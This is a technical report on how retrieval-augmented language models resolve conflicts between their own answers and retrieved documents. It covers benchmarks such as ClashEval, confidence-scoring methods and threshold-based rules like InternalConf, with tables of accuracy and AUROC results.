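# Using a language model's own confidence to decide whether to follow a retrieved document, and why the best threshold differs between tasks

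## The choice between a model's own answer and a document

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents along with a question, usually documents that a search system has just found. This lets the model answer questions about recent events or private files, and it often corrects answers the model would otherwise get wrong. It also exposes the model to any errors in the documents. When a document contradicts something the model learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Some methods resolve the conflict by measuring how confident the model is in the answer it would give without the document. They keep that answer if the confidence is above a chosen threshold and use the document's answer otherwise.

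*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of such a conflict. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was asked which city Richard Daley served as mayor for 21 years. When it saw only the question, it correctly answered Chicago. It then received a document in which Daley was mayor of Philadelphia, with an instruction to weigh its own knowledge against the document before answering. The model wrote that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years, and that it had no specific information about Daley as mayor of any other city. But it also remarked on how much detail the document contained, and it followed the document and answered Philadelphia.

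In this example, Chicago is the model's internal answer, the one it gives without seeing a document (also called the closed-book answer). Philadelphia is the context answer, the one it gives when it relies on the document. Either can be right or wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, choosing between them doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct. The choice matters only when one is right and the other is wrong, because a right document can correct a wrong internal answer and a wrong document can displace a right one. A program can easily detect that the two answers differ, but not which one is right. A policy of always following the document fails when only the internal answer is right, and a policy of always ignoring it fails when only the context answer is right.

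### How often models follow a wrong document

Without a rule for when to follow a document, models lean heavily towards it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this tendency using 1,294 questions in six domains: drug dosages, news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a source page that contained the answer. The researchers then altered the answer in the page. They multiplied dosages, sports results and figures in the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant or comical changes to names and places, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Each model answered without a page, with the original page, and with the altered pages.

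When GPT-4o's internal answer was right and the page was wrong, the model gave the page's answer in 60.8% of cases, kept its own in 32.7%, and gave a third answer in the rest. Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six models tested, gave the wrong page's answer in 31.3% of such cases. When the page was right and GPT-4o's internal answer was wrong, GPT-4o gave the page's answer 90.3% of the time and kept its own 4.1% of the time. It was therefore roughly fifteen times as likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong page as to keep a wrong answer despite a right page. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) later found that GPT-4o abandoned correct answers 56.8% of the time when all the context was wrong, close to ClashEval's 60.8%.

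The size of the error in a document affects whether a model follows it. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered page but went back to 20 mg when the page showed 300 mg. Wu and colleagues also found that models follow the page more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. A rule based on confidence is meant to exploit this pattern.

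Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models show the same tendency. The closest recent counterpart, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. It used only multiple-choice questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Some of the false documents are hard to fault without medical training. One recommends, with references, draining the chest cavity after a stab wound that calls for draining the sac around the heart. Most responses took the false document's answer on every question set except FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims are blatant. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, and only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. The question sets were small (25 to 50 candidates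 each before the 80% filter), so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rates.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 10,932 medical questions. A single false sentence placed beside a question overturned an average of 51.5% of originally correct answers across 11 model configurations. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate on the unaltered questions. The researchers inserted these sentences rather than retrieving them, so the figures apply to RAG only by analogy.

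*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that instructions, and not just gaps in knowledge, strongly affect whether a model follows a false document. With one false sentence before the question and no guidance on which source to trust, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the sentence 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. Many of the questions were too obscure for the models to have answered anyway, but knowing the answer made no visible difference to GPT-5.5. In a variant where it was reminded of its earlier answer, it switched to the false one in 98.2% of cases where it had been right and 98.3% where it had been wrong. With instructions to answer from their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors, the same three models followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time.

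Simply telling the model to trust itself has two drawbacks. A model that ignores every document also ignores the correct ones, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. The instruction is also less reliable than those low rates imply. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to rely only on their own knowledge while a passage was in view. A later version of the paper added GPT-5.2, whose accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The test material probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata used bare one-sentence assertions, mostly about films and books, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages with realistic content.

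At the end of 2026, a model can often resist a false document when prompted to, but by default it still tends to follow a plausible one, even when it would have answered correctly without the document. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

### The confidence switch and the retrieval gate

A standing instruction treats every question alike. A confidence switch makes the choice question by question:

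`answer = internal_answer if confidence > threshold else context_answer`

The confidence is a score for the internal answer, usually between 0 and 1, and the threshold is a number chosen in advance. Suppose the model's score for Chicago is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. The switch returns Chicago. With a score of 0.6, it would return Philadelphia, the document's answer.

In this basic form, the switch never examines the document, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer will reject a correct document by the same rule that preserves the correct answer in the Chicago example. The method can help only to the extent that the model's right answers tend to score higher than its wrong ones. Even then, no single threshold suits every task. Other rules refine the comparison, for instance by also scoring the answer the model gives when it uses the document.

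A retrieval gate makes a similar comparison earlier, to decide whether to fetch documents at all. If confidence is high, the model answers at once; if it is low, the system searches and the model answers from the results. For short answers, a gate and a switch can produce the same output. Huang and colleagues note that ActiveRAG, a gating method from 2023, reduces to a confidence switch when the answer is short and the system retrieves only once. A gate avoids the search and the reading when confidence is high, so its best threshold depends partly on the resources a search uses. A switch chooses after the model has produced both answers, so only accuracy matters. If the document arrives regardless, because a user has pasted it in or the system always searches, only a switch applies.

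### A benchmark with right and wrong documents

Testing a switch between the model's own answer and the document requires questions with documents that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a record of how the model answers without them. Huang and colleagues built such a benchmark from six question sets and ran it on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and Llama-3-8B. They asked every question twice, once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one.

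For TriviaQA, NaturalQA and FreshQA, they retrieved correct documents from relevant websites, or had GPT-4o write them where necessary, and then had GPT-4o edit each correct document so that it led to a wrong answer. PopQA and ClashEval came with contrasting documents from earlier work. They created the sixth set, RedditQA, themselves. Its false documents are real Reddit posts in which people made factual mistakes unprompted. GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question around each mistake, and human annotators checked the question, the correct answer and the evidence for it. Every document in the benchmark contains some answer to its question, so the results don't apply to documents that are merely irrelevant.

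Three scores summarise a method's performance. True-context accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when the document is right, and it can reach 100%. False-context accuracy is the same share when the document is wrong. Its upper bound is the model's closed-book accuracy, on the reasoning that a wrong document cannot help with a question the model would have missed anyway. Situated faithfulness is the average of the two:

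situated faithfulness = (true-context accuracy + false-context accuracy) / 2 ≤ (100% + closed-book accuracy) / 2

The split matters because overall accuracy does not show which source produced an answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If a retrieved page supports the belief and the model answers "no", the model may have detected the conflict, ignored the page, or reproduced a memorised answer.

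Their results also cast some doubt on the upper bound, which is best read as a close approximation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly with documents that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, against 44.7% with no document, so a partly false document can still carry useful information. In Huang and colleagues' own data, GPT-4o mini also answered more ClashEval questions correctly with false documents and a warning that the document might be wrong (25.3%) than with no document (20.0%).

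The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores with plain document prompting, where the prompt contains the document, the question, three worked examples and an instruction to use the document. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from the formula above.

| Question set | Kind of question | Closed-book | True documents | False documents | Situated faithfulness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
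| TriviaQA | Trivia, mostly easy for models | 81.7 | 96.0 | 12.3 | 54.2 | 90.9 |
| RedditQA | Multiple choice on common mistakes | 80.7 | 96.0 | 12.5 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| NaturalQA | Questions of the kind people type into search engines | 62.0 | 88.7 | 10.3 | 49.5 | 81.0 |
| PopQA | Facts of varying obscurity | 56.7 | 97.7 | 11.0 | 54.4 | 78.4 |
| FreshQA | Time-sensitive facts | 53.0 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 49.3 | 76.5 |
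| ClashEval | Dosages, records, news, dates, names, places | 20.0 | 85.3 | 12.0 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini answered 81.7% of the questions correctly without documents. True documents raised that to 96.0%, and false ones cut it to 12.3%. With false documents, the model therefore lost about 85% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, though some of this was compliance, because the prompt told it to use the document. Its situated faithfulness was 54.2%. Ignoring every document would have scored 81.7% on the same measure, and choosing perfectly between the two sources would have scored about 91%. A confidence switch can therefore add at most about 9 percentage points on this set over ignoring the documents.

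Situated faithfulness gives right and wrong documents equal weight, as if half the documents a search returned were wrong. Few search systems are that bad, and the same scores can be reweighted for a better one. On TriviaQA, plain document prompting is more accurate than the closed-book model once more than about 83% of the documents are right. On the ClashEval questions, that figure drops to about 11%, because GPT-4o mini answers only one question in five correctly without a document, so a wrong document can rarely replace a right answer.

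## Measuring a model's confidence in its own answer

Researchers usually measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Calibration is a separate property. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score near 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by score, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of this gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so 0 is perfect.

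Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right. The right answers score 0.97 and 0.96, and the wrong ones 0.94 and 0.93. The AUROC is 1 because both right answers score higher than both wrong ones, and with a threshold of 0.95 the model keeps its two right answers and follows the document for the other two questions. But the average score is 0.95 while the accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.45. A designer who picked 0.5 as the natural threshold would keep all four answers. If the first wrong answer had scored 0.965 instead of 0.94, the right answer would have scored higher in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the AUROC would have been 0.75.

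Huang and colleagues describe the opposite problem. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so the switch either keeps every answer or takes every document. In a benchmark where half the documents are wrong, accuracy is about 50% either way. Ranking power therefore limits how much a switch can improve accuracy, while calibration affects where the threshold should go. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can fix the calibration but does not change the AUROC.

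### What each score needs

There are five common ways to score an answer. A switch has to generate the internal answer whichever score it uses, so the last column of the table counts only the additional work each score requires.

| Score | What it measures | Access needed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | How probable the model found the words of its answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
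| Agreement among samples | How often the model repeats the answer when asked again | Text output | Several to dozens of extra answers |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | Text output | A few words, or one short call |
| Self-evaluation | Whether the model calls its answer true or false | Token probabilities, or text output with repeated calls | One short call, or several |
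| Hidden-state probe | What a small classifier predicts from the model's internal activations | The model's weights and a set of labelled questions | Training, then almost none |

The choice of confidence measure often depends on whether the model's token probabilities are available. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 and found that none of the three endpoints exposed usable token probabilities. The study reached the models through an intermediary, so a direct connection might expose more. Some older models do provide token probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), for example, uses those from GPT-4.1 mini.

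### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer. The length-normalised version takes the geometric mean instead:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

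For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root, which corrects for length, is about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.7, the switch would keep the model's answer if it used the cube root but take the document's answer if it used the product. ActiveRAG uses a stricter rule that tests each token separately, and it would reject this answer because 0.5 is below the threshold. With GPT-4o mini, Huang and colleagues found that scoring the whole answer gave an average situated faithfulness of 66.9%, compared with 66.4% for testing each token, a difference too small to matter.

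For multiple-choice questions, a program can measure the model's confidence in an option by dividing that option's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all the options. If the four options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the confidence in the first is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

The same answer can get very different confidence scores depending on the prompt before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open-weight models on four question sets and recomputed their token probabilities under different prompts. When the prompt was only the question, the average score was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568, barely better than guessing. Under the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average score was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A system should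 therefore record the probabilities while the model is generating its answer, and it needs a new threshold when the prompt changes.

### Repeated answers

Agreement among samples, also called self-consistency, can be measured from the model's text alone. The program asks the model the same question several times with some randomness in the generation, groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois", and uses the largest group's share as the confidence score. If seven of ten answers are Chicago, the score is 0.7. A more elaborate variant, semantic entropy, groups two answers if each implies the other and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.

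The main drawback is the amount of computation, which *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) puts at tens of generation calls per question. Using fewer samples makes the score coarse, since ten samples can only produce multiples of 0.1. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

Huang and colleagues tried agreement in place of sequence probability on Llama-3-8B. With an untuned threshold, average situated faithfulness fell from 58.7% to 55.7%. After they tuned the threshold for each question set, the two methods scored almost the same, with 60.7% for agreement and 60.6% for sequence probability. Agreement had looked worse because its scores were on a different scale. Even after tuning, the extra calls it needed produced no measurable improvement.

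### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model, after its answer, for only "the probability that your guess is correct". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests a number from 0 to 100 and divides it by 100. Some replies contain no usable number, so a system needs a default action. Sah and colleagues retrieved documents in those cases.

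Stated confidence tends to be too high and to cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If most answers have the same score, a threshold can do little to separate them. Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers that the models had not produced, and the stated confidence barely distinguished a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

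Larger commercial models are also overconfident, but their confidence scores still carry some information. In Sah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 stated an average confidence of 0.85, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The corresponding figures were 0.88 and 38% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.66 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 5. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.43 and 0.53. Exact matching rejects right answers that use different words, so the models are probably less overconfident than these figures suggest. Nearly all of the error was overconfidence, which a threshold chosen from data can partly offset.

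Final answers tended to be better when the model stated higher confidence, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation between confidence and final answer quality was 0.28 to 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This is only indirect evidence about the model's internal answers, which it gives without a document, because most of the final answers drew on retrieved documents.

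Self-evaluation asks a narrower question. The program shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. The code in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space, which a model treats as different tokens. When token probabilities are unavailable, a program can ask the model several times and calculate the share of "true" replies, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes.

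Whether self-evaluation improves on sequence probability depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, self-evaluation cut the ECE of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 0.134 to between 0.064 and 0.080, depending on the prompt. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, self-evaluation raised the ECE from 0.119 to more than 0.27.

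A switch can also use the model's true-or-false verdict directly, without probabilities or a threshold. When Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B, the model labelled most of its answers true, including many wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it labelled 88% of its right answers true but only 37% of its wrong answers false. Across the six question sets, it labelled between 37% and 54% of its wrong answers false.

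### Reading hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form:

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training requires questions with known answers, which must not be reused for testing. After training, scoring an answer takes one weighted sum over the hidden state.

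*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that such a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence on four factual question sets, for two families of open-weight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also trained models to state the probe's score, so users would not need access to hidden states. Neither the probe nor the retrained models could detect mistakes that a model made consistently.

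Probes are also sensitive to a change of task. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe's ranking carried over from factual questions but its probability scale did not, so a threshold set on factual questions would have been wrong. The ranking can also fail to carry over. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* cites a 2025 finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different forms of factual recall, but not between very different ones.

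A probe may also be detecting question difficulty, which is easier to measure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes on models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of question difficulty in comparisons between answers to different questions. Recognising hard questions still helps a switch, but it may not require a probe.

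### Confidence in the document's answer

All five methods can also score the context answer. Huang and colleagues measured how well sequence probability ranked both kinds of answer. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B, internal | Llama-3-8B, context | GPT-4o mini, internal | GPT-4o mini, context | GPT-4o, internal | GPT-4o, context |
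|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.6 | 50.3 | 82.1 | 52.4 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| RedditQA | 66.8 | 54.9 | 87.4 | 48.1 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| NaturalQA | 70.2 | 54.5 | 76.4 | 56.7 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| PopQA | 80.5 | 49.2 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 86.2 | 41.5 |
| FreshQA | 76.2 | 57.8 | 78.6 | 50.2 | 80.0 | 56.1 |
| ClashEval | 74.7 | 56.7 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 83.8 | 56.4 |

In every pairing, the models' confidence was a better guide to whether their own answers were right than to whether the document's were. The AUROC ranged from 66.8 to 87.4 for internal answers and from 41.5 to 63.7 for context answers. On PopQA, all three models were, if anything, slightly more confident when the document was wrong. This is probably because a model can assign high probability to an answer it copies from a document, whether or not the document is correct. The score would then reflect how clearly the document states an answer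 rather than the answer's accuracy.

Documents can also inflate a model's confidence without supplying an answer. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) added three irrelevant documents to medical multiple-choice questions. The average confidence of Phi-3.5, another small Microsoft model, in its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on where the documents appeared in the prompt. Most of the nine models tested did not react this way, but a confidence score for the model's own answer should still come from a prompt with no document in it.

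Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On ClashEval, GPT-4o's confidence in its internal answers had an AUROC of 83.8 but an ECE of 27.6%. On RedditQA, the ECE was lower, at 10.1%, but so was the AUROC, at 71.8. Rescaling Llama-3-8B's scores on NaturalQA improved calibration but not ranking, cutting the ECE from 24.2% to 2.6% and leaving the AUROC at about 70.

### Simple and elaborate scores

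On 50 very hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for self-evaluation. Stated confidence did best on a different measure, which tracks the error rate as the model answers more of the questions it is less sure about. With so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

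In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, testing 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores as ways to decide when to search against eight methods designed for that purpose. Every method ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with 500 questions from each of six question sets. The table shows the best result of each type, chosen after the results were known, with the average number of language-model calls per question in brackets. The last three sets require combining several facts.

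| Question set | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty score | Best purpose-built method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.6% (1.0) | 51.2% (1.8) | 49.6% (2.0) |
| SQuAD | 31.2% (1.0) | 31.8% (2.0) | 29.8% (4.3) |
| TriviaQA | 61.0% (1.0) | 66.2% (1.3) | 66.6% (4.1) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.4% (1.0) | 38.4% (2.0) | 45.6% (5.8) |
| HotpotQA | 41.0% (1.0) | 41.4% (2.0) | 43.8% (3.5) |
| MuSiQue | 10.0% (1.0) | 10.4% (2.0) | 14.0% (3.6) |

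On the three simpler sets, the uncertainty scores matched the accuracy of the purpose-built methods to within the margin of error, with fewer calls. On the harder sets, the best purpose-built method led by 2.4 to 7.2 percentage points, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable there too.

DRAGIN's lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably doesn't come from better confidence estimates. It searches repeatedly and rewrites its queries as it goes. Its AUROC for detecting whether the model already knew the answer was 0.46 on that set, slightly worse than guessing. A basic score, the model's average uncertainty about each next token, reached 0.68. A switch that decides whether to follow a single document can't benefit from repeated searches, so the AUROC results are more relevant to it than the accuracy figures.

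Among the 27 scores, the more complex ones were not reliably better. The researchers tried five ways of turning each score into a decision, from a plain threshold to a small neural network. Averaged over all five, the mean token probability of the answer ranked first for final accuracy. A blend of all the scores ranked last, although it did much better when the researchers picked the best decision method for each question set. Scores that measured how unusual the model's hidden states were also ranked poorly, but this result does not cover probes trained to predict correctness from hidden states. When token probabilities are available, their average is a sensible baseline, and a score that needs more computation should beat it on the questions the system will face.

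## Rules that turn confidence into a choice of source

Choosing an answer from confidence scores requires a rule, and different rules can give different answers from the same scores. The six rules below all start from an internal answer and a context answer, but differ in which of the two they check and how. Huang and colleagues tested all six and named four of them: InternalConf, InternalEval, ContextConf and ContextEval. "Raw comparison" and "percentile comparison" are plainer names for token probability correction and its calibrated version, both from ClashEval.

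### Six rules applied to one question

Suppose a user asks when a town library opened. The model's internal answer is 1932, and the document says 1937. The system has four pieces of information:

- The model's confidence in 1932 is 0.62, which is higher than 70% of the scores its internal answers usually get.
- Its confidence in 1937, with the document in view, is 0.91, which is higher than only 30% of the scores its context answers usually get.
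- When asked whether 1932 is true or false, the model replies "False".
- When asked whether the document is correct, the model also replies "False".

| Rule | Procedure | In the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternalConf | Keep the internal answer if its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise take the context answer | 0.62 is above 0.5 | 1932 |
| InternalEval | Keep the internal answer if the model calls it true; otherwise take the context answer | The model calls 1932 false | 1937 |
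| ContextConf | Take the context answer if its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise keep the internal answer | 0.91 is above 0.5 | 1937 |
| ContextEval | Take the context answer if the model calls the document correct; otherwise keep the internal answer | The model calls the document incorrect | 1932 |
| Raw comparison | Take the answer with the higher token probability | 0.91 is higher than 0.62 | 1937 |
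| Percentile comparison | Take the answer that ranks higher among scores of its own kind | The 70th percentile is higher than the 30th | 1932 |

Three rules return 1932 and three return 1937. InternalConf, the confidence switch from the start of this report, would return 1937 if its threshold were 0.7 instead of 0.5. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes a similar rule that uses a threshold of 0.7 for all three open-weight models. Above 0.7, the system relies on the model's memory. Below it, the system examines the document, which is more cautious than accepting the document's answer outright.

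In InternalEval, the model evaluates its own answer without seeing the document. In ContextEval, it evaluates the document given the question, without seeing its own answer. Because the model makes these judgments separately, it can reject both its answer and the document.

InternalConf can stop as soon as confidence in the internal answer clears the threshold, so the model may not have to read the document. Both comparison rules always need the internal answer and the answer based on the document. Percentile comparison also needs a sample of earlier confidence scores for each kind of answer, but those earlier answers don't have to be labeled right or wrong.

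### Why raw comparison favours the document

Wu and colleagues found that the raw probabilities of internal and context answers aren't directly comparable. Those of internal answers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those of context answers clustered near 1, probably because a model assigns high probability to text it is copying. If the internal probabilities were spread perfectly evenly, only one internal answer in twenty would have a higher probability than a context answer at 0.95.

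Percentile comparison corrects for this by ranking each score against other scores of the same kind. A score of 0.62 may be fairly high for an answer from the model's own knowledge, while 0.91 may be rather low for one copied from the document. The table shows how both rules performed on ClashEval, as percentages.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy | Wrong page followed | Wrong internal answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
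| GPT-4o | None | 61.5 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | Raw comparison | 69.3 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | Percentile comparison | 75.4 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9 | 31.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Raw comparison | 59.6 | 25.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentile comparison | 70.1 | 11.0 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3 | None | 50.0 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3 | Raw comparison | 55.6 | 23.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3 | Percentile comparison | 64.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 |

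The last two columns correspond to what ClashEval calls context bias and prior bias. For GPT-4o with no rule, the values in these columns are half the rates given earlier, which is consistent with dividing by the total number of cases when each kind of conflict makes up half of them.

Doubling the figures gives the rate within each kind of conflict. With percentile comparison, GPT-4o followed a wrong page about 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it kept its own wrong answer when the page was right about 17% of the time instead of 4%. The method therefore reduces total errors if the two kinds of conflict are equally common, but increases them if nearly all the pages are right.

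Wu and colleagues also replaced final answers with internal ones at random, until the share of wrong internal answers kept was the same 8.5%. Accuracy was 57.5%, lower than with no correction, so using the internal answer more often doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

### The rules at their default settings

Huang and colleagues compared the rules on their six question sets, and the table gives the averages in percent. The first two columns of figures show true-context and false-context accuracy for GPT-4o mini, and the others show situated faithfulness. None of these results uses a tuned threshold, but percentile comparison uses a calibration set for its rankings.

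| Rule | GPT-4o mini, right documents | GPT-4o mini, wrong documents | GPT-4o mini, average | GPT-4o, average | Llama-3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document prompting | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| ContextConf | 88.0 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| Raw comparison | 90.0 | 26.7 | 58.4 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| Percentile comparison | 82.6 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| ContextEval | 87.4 | 39.6 | 63.5 | 72.4 | 53.1 |
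| InternalEval | 79.7 | 50.3 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 54.1 |
| InternalConf | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 | 74.3 | 58.7 |
| Ignoring every document | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 47.4 |

InternalConf had the highest average for all three models. This fits the AUROC results in the previous section, where confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well for internal answers but was close to chance for context answers. ContextConf relies entirely on confidence in the context answer. With GPT-4o mini it barely improved on plain prompting, probably because almost every answer copied from the document clears a threshold of 0.5. Each set has only 176 to 300 test questions, so small gaps, such as the 1.9 points between InternalConf and InternalEval on GPT-4o mini, are weak evidence that one method is better.

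The last row shows a system that ignores every document, which is a harder baseline to beat than plain prompting. For GPT-4o mini, ContextConf and raw comparison both scored lower than this system. InternalConf beat it by 7.9 points for GPT-4o mini and 11.3 for Llama-3-8B, but by only 3.5 for GPT-4o, which answers more questions correctly without documents. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o scored 90.5% with InternalConf and 90.7% with no documents, so the rule didn't help there.

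Every rule also gives up some accuracy when the document is right. InternalConf raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with wrong documents from 10.1% to 52.5%, but it lowered accuracy with right documents from 93.3% to 81.4%. The size of this loss varies a great deal between question sets:

| Question set, GPT-4o mini | Right documents, plain prompting | Right documents, InternalConf | Wrong documents, plain prompting | Wrong documents, InternalConf |
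|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 96.0 | 89.6 | 12.3 | 77.0 |
| RedditQA | 96.0 | 82.3 | 12.5 | 79.5 |
| NaturalQA | 88.7 | 84.0 | 10.3 | 49.3 |
| PopQA | 97.7 | 84.0 | 11.0 | 50.0 |
| FreshQA | 96.3 | 83.6 | 2.3 | 38.3 |
| ClashEval | 85.3 | 64.6 | 12.0 | 20.6 |

On TriviaQA, InternalConf lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 6.4 points when the documents were right and raised it by 64.7 when they were wrong. On ClashEval, it lowered the score by 20.7 points with right documents and raised it by 8.6 with wrong ones, so it did worse overall than plain prompting even though half the documents were wrong. Few of GPT-4o mini's own answers were right on that set, and at a threshold of 0.5 it kept many of the wrong ones.

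### Where percentile comparison fails

Percentile comparison did better than raw comparison for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but for GPT-4o it did worse on all six sets, lowering the average from 73.0 to 67.3. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, from 84.8 to 72.4. On TriviaQA questions with wrong documents, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 48.7%.

A percentile shows only how an answer ranks among the model's other answers, so half of a model's internal answers fall in the lower half however much it knows. Huang and colleagues point out that this causes trouble when the model knows a subject well and half the documents are wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a confidence of 0.80 in an internal answer, which is only the 20th percentile because most of its answers score higher. The context answer is at the 90th percentile. The internal answer has an 80% chance of being right. The document's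 chance is close to 50%, because half the documents are wrong and the model's confidence in a copied answer is little help in telling which. The rule still follows the document because the context answer has the higher percentile.

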